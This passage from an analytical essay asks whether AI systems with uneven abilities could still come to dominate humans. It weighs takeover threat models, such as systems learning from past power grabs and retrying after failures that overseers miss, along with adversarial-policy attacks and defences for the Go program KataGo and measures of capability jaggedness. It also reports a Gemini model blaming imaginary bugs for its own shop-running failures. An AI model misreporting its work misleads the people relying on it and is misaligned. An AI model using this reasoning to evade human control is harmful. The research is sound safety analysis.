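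If accumulated knowledge was decisive, the prediction depends on how a system gets its knowledge. An AI system trained on text starts with a large part of what people have written down, but written knowledge has gaps. Franklin's ships carried an extensive library, but his men did not learn to hunt seals from it. However, copies of a program could pass on what they learn almost perfectly, which would put *r* close to 1 in the model above. On this account, limits on what copies can store and share would be an important safeguard.

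*Limits to Learning* uses the cultural account to argue against a sudden takeover. A program can become superhuman at the board game Go by playing against itself, which gives it unlimited practice. Nobody can practice taking over the world that way, so a system that tried would have to fail first, and people would notice. This is a good argument against a lone system succeeding at its first attempt, but a weaker one against gradual change. Humans came to dominate without practicing the whole task, since each new weapon or farming method was useful in itself. A system could also learn from the recorded failures of people who tried to gain power.

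Miles argues in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* that high human intelligence depends on cooperation in very large groups, and that the change that made those groups possible also brought compassion. He worries that AI developers might produce the intelligence without that change. He puts the odds against compassion at a billion to one, because only one species in more than a billion has developed it. That figure is not a usable probability for AI, because engineers, unlike evolution, choose what they train a system to do. But he is right that an AI system could have the abilities that made humans dominant without the traits that sometimes restrain that dominance.

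Humans had the abilities that made them dominant long before they became dominant, so abilities that have little effect now could still lead to dominance later. People in Africa 150,000 years ago had large brains and language, or something close to it, but they had little effect on most other species. Their knowledge built up slowly because they were few, lived in scattered groups and had to teach every child from the beginning. Copies of a program do not have those limits, although their experiments in the physical world would still take time.

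## Testing whether strengths make up for weaknesses

Humans came to dominate larger and faster animals, so some of their strengths made up for some of their weaknesses. Whether the same would happen in another contest depends on how abilities combine to produce success. For example, if competitor A scores 0.5, 0.5 and 4 on three abilities and B scores 1 on each, the winner depends on the rule for combining the scores.

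| Rule | A | B | Winner | A task it might fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.5 | 1 | B | A convoy that moves at the speed of its slowest ship |
| Product | 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 = 1 | 1 | Tie | A plan whose steps must all succeed |
| Average | 5 ÷ 3 = 1.67 | 1 | A | A decathlon, which adds up points |
| Maximum | 4 | 1 | A | A search that needs only one success |

These results depend on using B as the unit. If A is the unit instead, A scores 1 on everything and B scores 2, 2 and 0.25. B then wins by the average, 1.42 to 1, and by the maximum, 2 to 1, but loses by the minimum, 0.25 to 1. Only the product gives the same result with either unit, because changing the unit of an ability multiplies both sides' products by the same number. The other rules need a common scale for different abilities, such as points, money or the chance of success, and nobody has one for strength and language.

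Under the weakest-link rule, the overall score is the minimum of the ability scores. People reassured by an AI system's weaknesses often apply this rule with humans as the unit, and conclude that a system cannot win if it is below human level at any ability it needs. But if strength is a needed ability and gorillas are the unit, humans score below 1, and the same rule implies that gorillas dominate humans. Humans likewise fail on speed when cheetahs are the unit. Since humans dominate both animals, the rule is wrong if its list of needed abilities includes strength or speed. A defender can drop those traits from the list, but then has to show that the AI system's weak abilities belong on it.

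The human case doesn't show which of the other rules is right. Suppose humans score 0.3 on strength, 1 on eyesight and 1,000 on technology relative to gorillas. These invented figures give a product of 300, an average of about 334 and a maximum of 1,000, so humans win under all three rules. We could tell the rules apart only in a contest with a much smaller lead.

Some abilities may also be irreplaceable. Under the product rule, a score of zero on one ability makes the total zero. Humans score low on strength and speed, but not zero. If they had lacked hands, or a way to learn from one another, perhaps no other ability would have made up for it. Human history provides no test of this, because every human society has had both.

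Most real contests combine the two rules. Hunters who want to kill a bison have to find it, get close, wound it and follow it, and a failure at any step ruins the hunt. But they can choose between spears, a pit and a cliff, and only one of these methods has to work. Success with any one method is roughly a product of performance at each step, while overall success is closer to the maximum across methods. A group with several ways to reach a goal can avoid the ones that expose its weaknesses, as people do when they control gorillas by means that don't require matching their strength.

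Chess programs made up for poor judgment with fast calculation. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, although it judged positions more crudely than he did. It examined about 200 million positions a second, so it could work out consequences that a grandmaster had to estimate. The same approach did not produce strong programs for Go, a board game with far more possible moves and positions that are harder to score. Go programs reached professional level only after researchers added neural networks trained to judge positions. How well calculation makes up for poor judgment therefore depends on the task.

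### Help with the weak tasks

A competitor can also get someone else to do what it does badly. *On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) models a job whose output is the product of the scores on all its tasks, which economists call O-ring production after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The two workers in the model are an AI system and a person, but it fits any pair. If dividing the job is cheap enough, each task goes to whichever worker does it better, so output is the product of max(*aᵢ*, *bᵢ*) over all the tasks, where *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the two workers' scores on task *i*.

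In the example, A and B each produce 1 when working alone. If B does the first two tasks and A does the third, they produce 1 × 1 × 4 = 4. A has not improved at anything, but it no longer does the two tasks it is bad at.

The gain is smaller when the job is hard to divide. Suppose that whoever does the second task must also do the third. A scores 0.5 × 4 = 2 on that pair and B scores 1, so their best joint output is 2. If the three tasks are inseparable, output stays at 1. Coey expects people to reorganize jobs to make them easier to divide, because a very uneven worker makes this profitable. The gain also depends on someone knowing who is better at each task. If A wrongly keeps the first task, output falls from 4 to 2.

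Coey's model measures what the two produce together but not who controls it, and it assumes that the helper goes along with the plan. Control and the helper's cooperation both matter a great deal for dominance.

Dogs and horses greatly extend human abilities. A police dog can follow a scent that its handler cannot smell, without knowing why the police want the fugitive. A rider can keep up with bison that would outrun any person on foot. Tools also extend human abilities. A person with a telescope can see detail that an eagle would miss. Coey uses "scaffolding" to mean the investment needed to give a worker only the tasks it does well. For dogs and horses, this included many generations of breeding and months of training for each working animal.

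Animal helpers increased human dominance but probably did not start it. People had reached Australia long before the first clear evidence of domestic dogs, from about 15,000 years ago, and modern domestic horses spread only about 4,000 years ago. People were helping each other and using tools long before they domesticated either animal.

Relying on a helper creates a new weakness. In the fall of 1872, influenza left most of the horses in North American cities too sick to work. When a great fire broke out in Boston that November, firefighters had to haul their engines by hand. In the example, A falls from 4 back to 1 without B's help. Tools can fail in the same way when there is no fuel or when nobody is left who can make them, which is how the Polar Inuit lost the kayak and the bow.

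Horses can fall sick or throw a rider, but they cannot agree to stop work until people treat them better, as human helpers can. Human helpers can also warn others about what they have been asked to do. People who do the tasks an AI system does poorly can do both, provided they understand what the tasks are for.

The dependence may not last. In 2005 two American amateurs using ordinary computers won an online chess tournament in which grandmasters also had computer help. The amateurs were good at judging which program to trust and when. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little, which in Coey's model means the program now has the higher score on every task. Similarly, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from roughly 25 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960, as tractors and trucks took over their work.

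### Trying again

A weakness also matters less to a competitor that can fail and try again. Suppose a plan has five steps, four that each succeed 99% of the time and one that succeeds 10% of the time. The plan succeeds with probability 0.99⁴ × 0.10, or about 9.6%. Making the four good steps perfect would raise this only to 10%, so the weak step almost entirely determines the chance of success on a single attempt. But in 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.096)²⁰, or about 87%.

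Coey observes that a system's best performance matters most when one success is enough, as with a correct mathematical proof that others can easily check, and its worst matters most when one failure can do irreversible harm. Human groups have long been able to treat hunting as the first kind of problem, because if a method fails, or even kills a hunter, others can try something else the next day. A solitary predator that breaks a leg will probably starve.

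Repetition can help the weaker side too. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes Obscuro, a superhuman program for fog-of-war chess, in which players see only part of the board. Obscuro has a small probability of choosing replies that lose in two moves, so a beginner who always opens with the same two moves as White will eventually beat it. But if the losing replies came up once in 1,000 games, the beginner would probably lose the other 999, so this strategy is useful only when a single win is worth that many losses.

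The 87% figure assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. Suppose instead that the competitor can do the weak step in one kind of situation out of ten and never in the other nine. If it faces the same situation every time, 20 attempts will produce a success only about 10% of the time. A single attempt succeeds about as often under either assumption, so the average success rate alone cannot distinguish them. The tester would have to repeat the same situation many times and see whether the result changes.

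A failure may also end the attempts. If the first failure always does, the chance of success stays at 9.6%. If each failure has a one-in-five chance of alerting an opponent who then prevents further attempts, the chance of succeeding within 20 attempts is about 35%. An ability that looks too unreliable to matter can therefore be dangerous when its failures go unnoticed, even if it would be nearly harmless once people noticed them and responded.

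### Go programs and a hidden weakness

The weakest-link rule applies again when an opponent can choose what the contest will test. Suppose A and B compete on just one of their three abilities. If B chooses, it picks one of the first two and A loses. If they choose at random, A loses two times out of three, even though its average score is higher. If A chooses, it picks the third and wins, 4 to 1.

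The best-documented case of an opponent finding such a weakness comes from Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling all the empty points next to it. A stronger player often gives a weaker one extra stones at the start. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one, and later programs became much stronger.

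KataGo, the strongest Go program open to the public, learned mostly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search then explores how the game might continue. Researchers measure the amount of search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. It plays at a superhuman level with only 64 visits.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. The adversary's search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Wang and colleagues could run any position through that network but had no access to the numbers inside it. The adversary first played early versions of KataGo,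 then stronger ones as it improved.

The first adversary used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's training and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which let the adversary end the game while it was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then added a fixed rule to KataGo that prevented this, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. So they trained another adversary against the repaired program.

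The new adversary, trained with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, exploited a more serious weakness. It got KataGo to form a large group of stones in a ring, then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games.

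More search helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games with 10 million visits per move, which would take over an hour for each move on good home equipment. With only 50 games, the true loss rate could be anywhere from a little under 60% to a little over 80%. Search is one of KataGo's great strengths, but even this much of it could not reliably make up for a weakness in its neural network.

The adversary is bad at Go. According to *Human games*, a page on the project's website, Tony Wang beat it convincingly although he was a novice. The test was a little unfair to the adversary, which predicted his moves as if he were KataGo, but others repeated the result. No single ranking of skill fits these players, since novices beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats novices.

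People could also learn the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. RobertJasiek, in the Go forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, gives Pelrine's record against a strong program as 14 wins in 15 games. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones, a head start with which a professional would beat practically any normal opponent.

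### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where a ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new version, even when KataGo used only 32 visits of search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

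Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense on later versions of KataGo and tried two other defenses. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

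| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Small ring, last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
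| KataGo after nine rounds | Long ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not recapture because a rule forbids repeating an earlier position. All the other attacks in the table are variants of the ring. People find these variants about equally easy to defend against and can explain the danger to a beginner. KataGo learned to handle the variants it had practiced but still lost to new ones.

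The defenses did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, adds that the ring attack on the December 2023 version won only 27% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits. The separately trained attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won 4% at 4,096. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them.

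Tseng and colleagues nevertheless think attackers have the advantage, because they always found a successful attack, often with a small fraction of the computing power used to train the defended program. Their evidence supports this for the defenses they tried, but it doesn't show that a robust Go program is impossible. They suggest that training against a much larger variety of attacks might produce one.

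In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer suggested an explanation for the weakness. Ring-shaped groups are rare when KataGo plays itself, so it has too few examples to learn from. They also vary enormously in the size of the ring, the stones inside it and how many empty points each group has left. What KataGo learns about ordinary groups does not carry over well to them. He thinks any one attacker finds one or two flaws more or less by chance and stops looking, while many other flaws remain.

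He had earlier blamed convolutional networks after finding the same misjudgment in several other Go programs around 2020 or 2021. The vision transformer result is evidence against that being the main cause. Tseng and colleagues instead suspect training by self-play, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never face certain positions. This seems likely, but they did not test it by training a strong program another way.

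Either way, the weakness is systematic. KataGo can examine 10 million positions and still misjudge the ring because it evaluates them all with the same network. When errors repeat like this, 20 attempts at a weak step are little better than one.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later work also treats superhuman Go programs as imperfect. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) cites the attacks on KataGo and adds that another superhuman program, ELF OpenGo, often mishandled ladders, a simple pattern that beginners learn. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) studies the difference between superhuman and perfect play in Connect Four and Chomp, two games simple enough for an exact solver to check every move. A program can have a high win rate in such games and still miss moves that guarantee a win.

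Training against opponents may reduce these gaps even when it doesn't remove them. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) froze several trained programs and trained a separate opponent to exploit each one. The program that had trained alone was easier to exploit than almost all the programs that had trained in two-player games.

In August 2026 the former world champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people could now beat the best Go programs by playing as if they were very bad at the game. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he said this confusing style worked even after giving the program a nine-stone head start, and that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about it when they played. Nobody can test the claim about AlphaGo, because DeepMind retired it in 2017, but the claim about nine stones is consistent with Pelrine's games. Ke Jie admits that the method exploits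 a bug and doesn't show real strength at Go.

In ordinary play, by comparison, the top-ranked human Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in a July 2026 match after receiving a two-stone head start, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* puts the value of the two stones at about 18 points. In the second game, Shin followed a known sequence of more than 50 moves without error, which settled a quarter of the board and left KataGo less room to create complications.

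Shin had studied KataGo for months and needed a two-stone handicap to beat it, whereas Pelrine gave a KataGo bot nine stones and won. They faced different versions of the program, so the handicaps aren't directly comparable, but the contrast still shows that exploiting a hidden weakness can help a player much more than great skill. Shin told The Korea Times that he could not say with confidence that he would keep winning with two stones.

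He also thought KataGo might be "too perfect" to take desperate risks when it was behind. Obscuro has a similar limitation. Its designers wanted it to play well against a perfect opponent, so it may do worse against weak players than a program made to exploit their mistakes. The adversary in the Go experiments, by contrast, is excellent against KataGo but easy for a novice to beat.

### Animals and people as opponents

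Few animals look for human weaknesses on purpose. Some elephants learn to break electric fences with their tusks, which conduct electricity poorly, and cockatoos in Sydney have learned from one another how to open household trash cans. These animals exploit a particular fence or lid, and only the animals that watch them learn how. Pathogens exploit human bodies very effectively, but through evolution rather than planning. So humans came to dominate other species without facing opponents that studied human weaknesses and shared what they found.

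The people who attacked KataGo had advantages that animals lack when they face humans. They could practice on their own copy of the program, which did not change while they studied it, and they could lose any number of games without harm. Each game ended with a clear result. Once they had a method that worked, they published it, and players elsewhere used it to beat other Go programs.

This is the strongest reason to doubt that an uneven AI system would benefit from its strengths as humans did. But people would not always have the same advantages against such a system. A company may refuse outsiders the access to test it, or change it while they are looking for a weakness. Without further training, the computer adversary trained on KataGo won only 6.1% and 3.5% of its games against two other Go programs. People adapted the method much more successfully, so part of what they had learned applied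 to programs they had not studied.

Finding a weakness can also take years. The first version of KataGo came out in 2019, and thousands of enthusiasts and professionals used it before Wang and colleagues published their attack in 2022. During that time, the weakness hardly helped human players. The delay did no harm in Go, because anyone could start another game. But if a system gained control of something important within three years, people might have no chance to use a weakness they found later.

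Coey argues that waiting for an AI system's worst ability to reach human level is not cautious, because if the system is very uneven, its average ability will be far above human level by then. That is right for many kinds of harm, but people might also be able to control a system through a weakness they can find and trigger at will. To rely on the weakness, they would need to find it in advance, check that it remains after each round of training, and have a way to make the system face situations that expose it. The rules of Go gave KataGo's opponents a way to do this, because KataGo had to respond on the same board, but a system acting in the world might be able to avoid the situations it handles badly.

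## Describing an AI system's uneven abilities

KataGo plays only Go, yet its weakness went unnoticed for years. The AI systems that worry people most can write, program, do mathematics and operate other software, so describing their strengths and weaknesses takes many measurements.

The word *jaggedness* comes from research on management consultants. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) ran two experiments with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, using GPT-4, then the most capable language model. In one, 385 consultants developed ideas for new products, and in the other, 373 solved a business problem using company figures and interviews. The researchers randomly assigned each consultant to work alone, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus a short introduction to using it well.

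On 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who had it completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster than consultants without it, and the quality of their work was more than 40% higher. On a separate business problem, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary between what AI does well and badly a "jagged technological frontier" because tasks that seem equally hard to people can fall on opposite sides of it.

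The researchers chose the business problem because it was beyond GPT-4, so the result doesn't show how common such problems are. They also measured people using GPT-4 rather than GPT-4 alone, and some of the harm may have come from consultants trusting it too much. But the consultants were professionals doing familiar work, and many evidently could not tell when to ignore its advice.

A profile with one score per ability does not show several kinds of unevenness. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a model may answer one question correctly and a similar one wrongly with equal confidence, and a small change in phrasing or formatting can change whether it answers correctly. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists other kinds, including larger models that do worse on certain tests and models whose accuracy falls when they reason for longer.

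### Choosing what to compare

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes three kinds of list on which to base a profile of an AI system's abilities. A list of mental abilities, such as memory and reasoning, can be short and draws on decades of psychology. But researchers have yet to show that a system's score on a memory test predicts how well it does practical work, and a list designed for humans may omit abilities that only machines have. Practical skills, such as programming and writing, are easier to interpret, but there are too many to test; one European catalogue lists about 14,000. Effects in use, such as which jobs people give a system, are closest to what governments care about, but they become visible only after its release.

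Practical skills and effects matter more to the question of dominance than mental abilities do, because a system that lacks a human ability may get the same result another way. Tracking mental abilities could still give an earlier warning, since a new one may improve many skills at once.

The second choice is whom to compare the system with. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The people and the AI system would do the same tasks under the same conditions, and the system's score on each of ten mental faculties would be the percentage of people it outperforms. Morris and colleagues recommend experts as the baseline for some practical skills, such as programming when the concern is computer security.

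Comparing a system with average adults can make it look more dangerous than it is, because the people trying to stop it would include experts. Comparing it with the best expert in every field can make it look less dangerous than it is, because no person has all those skills, just as no animal has both the cheetah's speed and the eagle's eyesight. The comparison with experts is fair only if they work together, as in a large company or government.

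The third choice is whether to test the model alone or with its tools. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, partly because companies often don't disclose how its parts work. They admit that this approach is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. For example, if the system can search the internet, a test meant to measure what it remembers about history will measure how well it searches instead.

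OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) illustrates how much this choice can matter. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games, despite having solved long-standing problems in mathematics. Its score tripled when OpenAI turned on two settings, one that let the model keep its earlier reasoning as it played and one that condensed the record of a long session. With these settings, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

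The model was the same for both scores. Someone studying the model alone could reasonably report the lower one, but dominance depends on what a group can do with its tools, so an assessment of human hunters would include their spears.

### Turning a profile into a number

Morris and colleagues propose a *jaggedness index* that summarizes how uneven a profile is. They first convert each result to a common scale. If a system scores *x* on a task, and people average *μ* with a standard deviation of *σ*, its converted score is

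*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary, so a *z* of 1 means that the system is one typical spread above the human average. Any *z* above 3 then becomes 3, and any below −3 becomes −3, so that a single extreme result cannot swamp the rest. The index *J* is the standard deviation of the *N* converted scores around their own mean, *z̄*:

*J* = √[((*z*₁ − *z̄*)² + … + (*z*ₙ − *z̄*)²) / *N*]

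The example compares two Google models on two tests. AIME 2025 is a 15-question mathematics contest for strong high school students, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples.

| | Mathematics (AIME 2025) | Visual reasoning (ARC-AGI-1) |
|---|---|---|
| Human average | 6.24 | 64.2% |
| Human standard deviation | 3.5 | 22.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 (*z* = 1.99) | 41% (*z* = −1.02) |
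| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 (*z* = 2.29) | 75% (*z* = 0.47) |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the mathematics score is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99 and the puzzle score is (41 − 64.2) / 22.8 = −1.02. If human scores follow a bell curve, these scores place the model in about the top 3% of contestants in mathematics and the bottom 16% of people on the puzzles. The mean of the two scores is 0.49, and each is about 1.50 from the mean, so the index is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro has a mean of 1.38 and an index of 0.91. It scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on both tests, but gained more on the puzzles, so its profile is more even.

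Morris and colleagues use these tests only to illustrate the method. With two tasks, the index is half the gap between the scores, and one more task could reverse the result. If Gemini 3 Pro scored −2 on a third task, its index would rise to 1.76, higher than the older model's index on two tasks.

A low index also doesn't show how capable a system is. A model that scores two standard deviations below the human average on every task has an index of 0, and so does one that scores two above it on every task. Readers therefore need the mean as well as the index, and even the two together don't show which abilities are weak.

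The human groups in the example also differ. The mathematics contestants had qualified by doing well in an earlier contest, while the puzzle solvers were more ordinary adults. Compared with ordinary adults, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, giving indexes of about 2.01 and 1.26. Both would look more jagged, though the newer model would still be the more even of the two.

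Tests that are too easy at the top also distort the index. A perfect score is 2.50 standard deviations above average on the contest and 1.57 on the puzzles, so a system with perfect scores on both would have an index of 0.47. The limit of 3 likewise gives a modest lead over people the same score as an enormous one. This is a serious problem when the concern is that an enormous lead might make up for weaknesses elsewhere.

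### The profiles of GPT-4 and GPT-5

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They tested ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists derived from more than a century of human test results.

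| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on every ability, but its scores were less even. The standard deviation of the ten scores rose from 2.7 points to 3.1, mainly because some abilities reached the maximum while long-term storage stayed at zero. These standard deviations are not jaggedness indexes in Morris's sense, because the points don't measure distance from a human average. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the Gemini example as a general trend.

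The zero means neither model could keep learning from experience after training. Both models scored low on retrieval because they often "hallucinate", meaning they state false information as fact.

An AI system's total score is less useful than its profile of scores across abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. This comparison suggests the weakest-link rule, but they calculate the total as an average. They acknowledge that a system with no long-term memory could score 90% and still be badly impaired. The scores also stop at the level of a well-educated adult, so they can't show that GPT-5 knows far more facts than any person.

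Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "capability contortion" when a system uses a strength to hide a weakness. For example, a model without long-term memory can reread a long record of its earlier work whenever it needs to. They think contortions create an illusion of general ability and fail on tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience. That may be right, but for dominance, what matters is how well a contortion compensates for the weakness. OpenAI's two settings were a contortion of this kind, and they let GPT-5.6 Sol finish a game it otherwise could not.

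In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still had scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) gives a more recent profile of several systems. The systems were strongest in factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning, working out the means to an end, and object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist out of sight. The order of abilities was much the same in every system, which suggests that similar training produces similar weaknesses.

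These estimates assume a softened weakest-link rule, in which success on each test item depends most on the weaker abilities. The ranking compares abilities within each system, so a low rank in planning does not necessarily mean a system plans worse than people.

### A profile for late 2026

Nobody has tested the newest systems on a single complete list of abilities with a human baseline, so a current profile must combine results measured on different scales.

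Mathematics is the clearest strength. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that mathematicians had worked on for decades. A *z* score would mean little here, because no person had solved it. One proof doesn't show how often the model succeeds on such problems, but a single success can be enough to settle a mathematical problem.

OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, did much better than its predecessors on unfamiliar interactive puzzles. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on September 3, 2026 by ARC Prize, which runs the test, gives a score of 62.7% at a cost of about $26,000. That run used ARC Prize's standard setup, which lets a model carry forward notes of its choice. With a setup that uses OpenAI's own memory features, Astra scored 99.9%, according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Forrester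 adds that Astra wrote its own software libraries during play to help with games it had not seen before.

The lower figure is better for comparing companies' models, and the higher one is better evidence of what Astra can do with good tools. Neither is a percentile, so 62.7% doesn't mean Astra beats 62.7% of people.

The evidence on computer use is older and less precise. In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner describes an experiment in which AI models ran online merchandise shops. Google's Gemini sold some merchandise, then wrote a blog post blaming its troubles on technical bugs, such as an unresponsive "publish" button. All but one of the bugs were imaginary. Gemini had been clicking in the wrong place without realizing it. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that GPT-5 was slower than people at some computer tasks. Both observations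 are about a year old, so they are a weak guide to systems that can now write their own tools.

Physical work is probably the largest remaining weakness, though the evidence is mostly indirect. In July 2026 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2, and *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI* quotes the company's claim that it can control whole humanoid robots "from feet to fingertips". The claim includes no success rate or comparison with a human worker. The test by Hendrycks and colleagues leaves out physical skills, so a system could score 100% and still be unable to carry a box upstairs.

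### How quickly weaknesses have closed

Any list of an AI system's weaknesses needs a date, because several of the best-known ones shrank or disappeared within two years, sometimes within months. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro was the first model to exceed 90% on ARC-AGI-1, the test behind the weak spot in Morris and colleagues' example. Khoja and Hiscott describe progress on two tests of spatial ability, SPACE and MindCube.

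| Test | Earlier score | Later score | Source for the later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 41% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 90.5% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 17.6% (GPT-5.1 Thinking) | 54.2% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* |
| ARC-AGI-3 | About 1% (earlier leading models) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra) | ARC Prize |
| Part of SPACE | 43.8% (GPT-4o) | 70.8% (GPT-5) | Khoja and Hiscott |
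| MindCube | 38.8% (GPT-4o) | 59.7% (GPT-5) | Khoja and Hiscott |

GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 came out about a month apart, and ARC-AGI-3 was only six months old when Astra was tested on it. On the spatial tests, GPT-5 still scored below the human average, which is 88.9% on the SPACE questions.

The table exaggerates the general rate of progress, because companies work hardest on weaknesses that have a well-known test. Scores can also rise because similar questions appeared in a model's training data. On long-term memory, by contrast, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero. In September 2026, Forrester judged that Astra could teach itself within a single session, which is still well short of a person's ability to remember last month's work.

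Researchers also replace tests that have become too easy. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* explains that the first two versions of its test measured passive problem-solving, while the third requires a system to adapt to a new environment as it acts. Test designers look for tasks that people can do and AI systems cannot, so they will keep publishing lists of AI weaknesses as long as such tasks remain. The existence of a list is therefore little evidence of whether systems are improving, and the relevant evidence is whether the tasks on it are becoming more obscure.

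A low score on a reasoning test doesn't always mean that an AI system reasons poorly. Khoja and Hiscott gave leading models Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test in which the solver completes patterns of shapes. They report that the models did worse than most people when shown the pictures, but scored 15 to 40 points higher, above most people, when given written descriptions of the same problems. An engineer found that models did much worse on ARC puzzles when he enlarged the grids without changing the logic. The models' main problem was probably seeing the puzzles rather than reasoning about them. Anyone who relied on these models being poor at reasoning would have underestimated them on tasks they could do in text.

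### Whether the unevenness will last

Toner gives four reasons to expect AI to stay uneven.

- **Some work is hard to check.** Developers now improve models by letting them attempt problems and rewarding success. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. The results of a business strategy may take years to appear.
- **Some knowledge is hard to give to a model.** A programmer can paste in a project's code. Toner contrasts this with a colleague who manages research grants at a university, and who has to know which instructions are out of date and whom to phone for an exception.
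- **Some settings have adversaries.** Nobody is trying to trick a scientist's AI assistant, but an enemy would try to trick a military one.
- **Physical work is different from mental work.** Toner's husband is a chemist who builds and adjusts his own equipment, and she doubts that a system without hands-on experience could advise him well.

Others expect that AI will soon do AI research and then fix whatever it is still bad at. Toner thinks they might be right. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but they also allow that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself until it had no relative weaknesses left.

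Automated research would help more with some of Toner's obstacles than with others. It cannot make a five-year business plan produce results sooner. But people learn to judge such plans from a few examples, so slow feedback is mainly a problem for training methods that need a great many attempts. A method that learned from few examples would largely avoid the problem, and finding one is the sort of task human or artificial AI researchers would work on.

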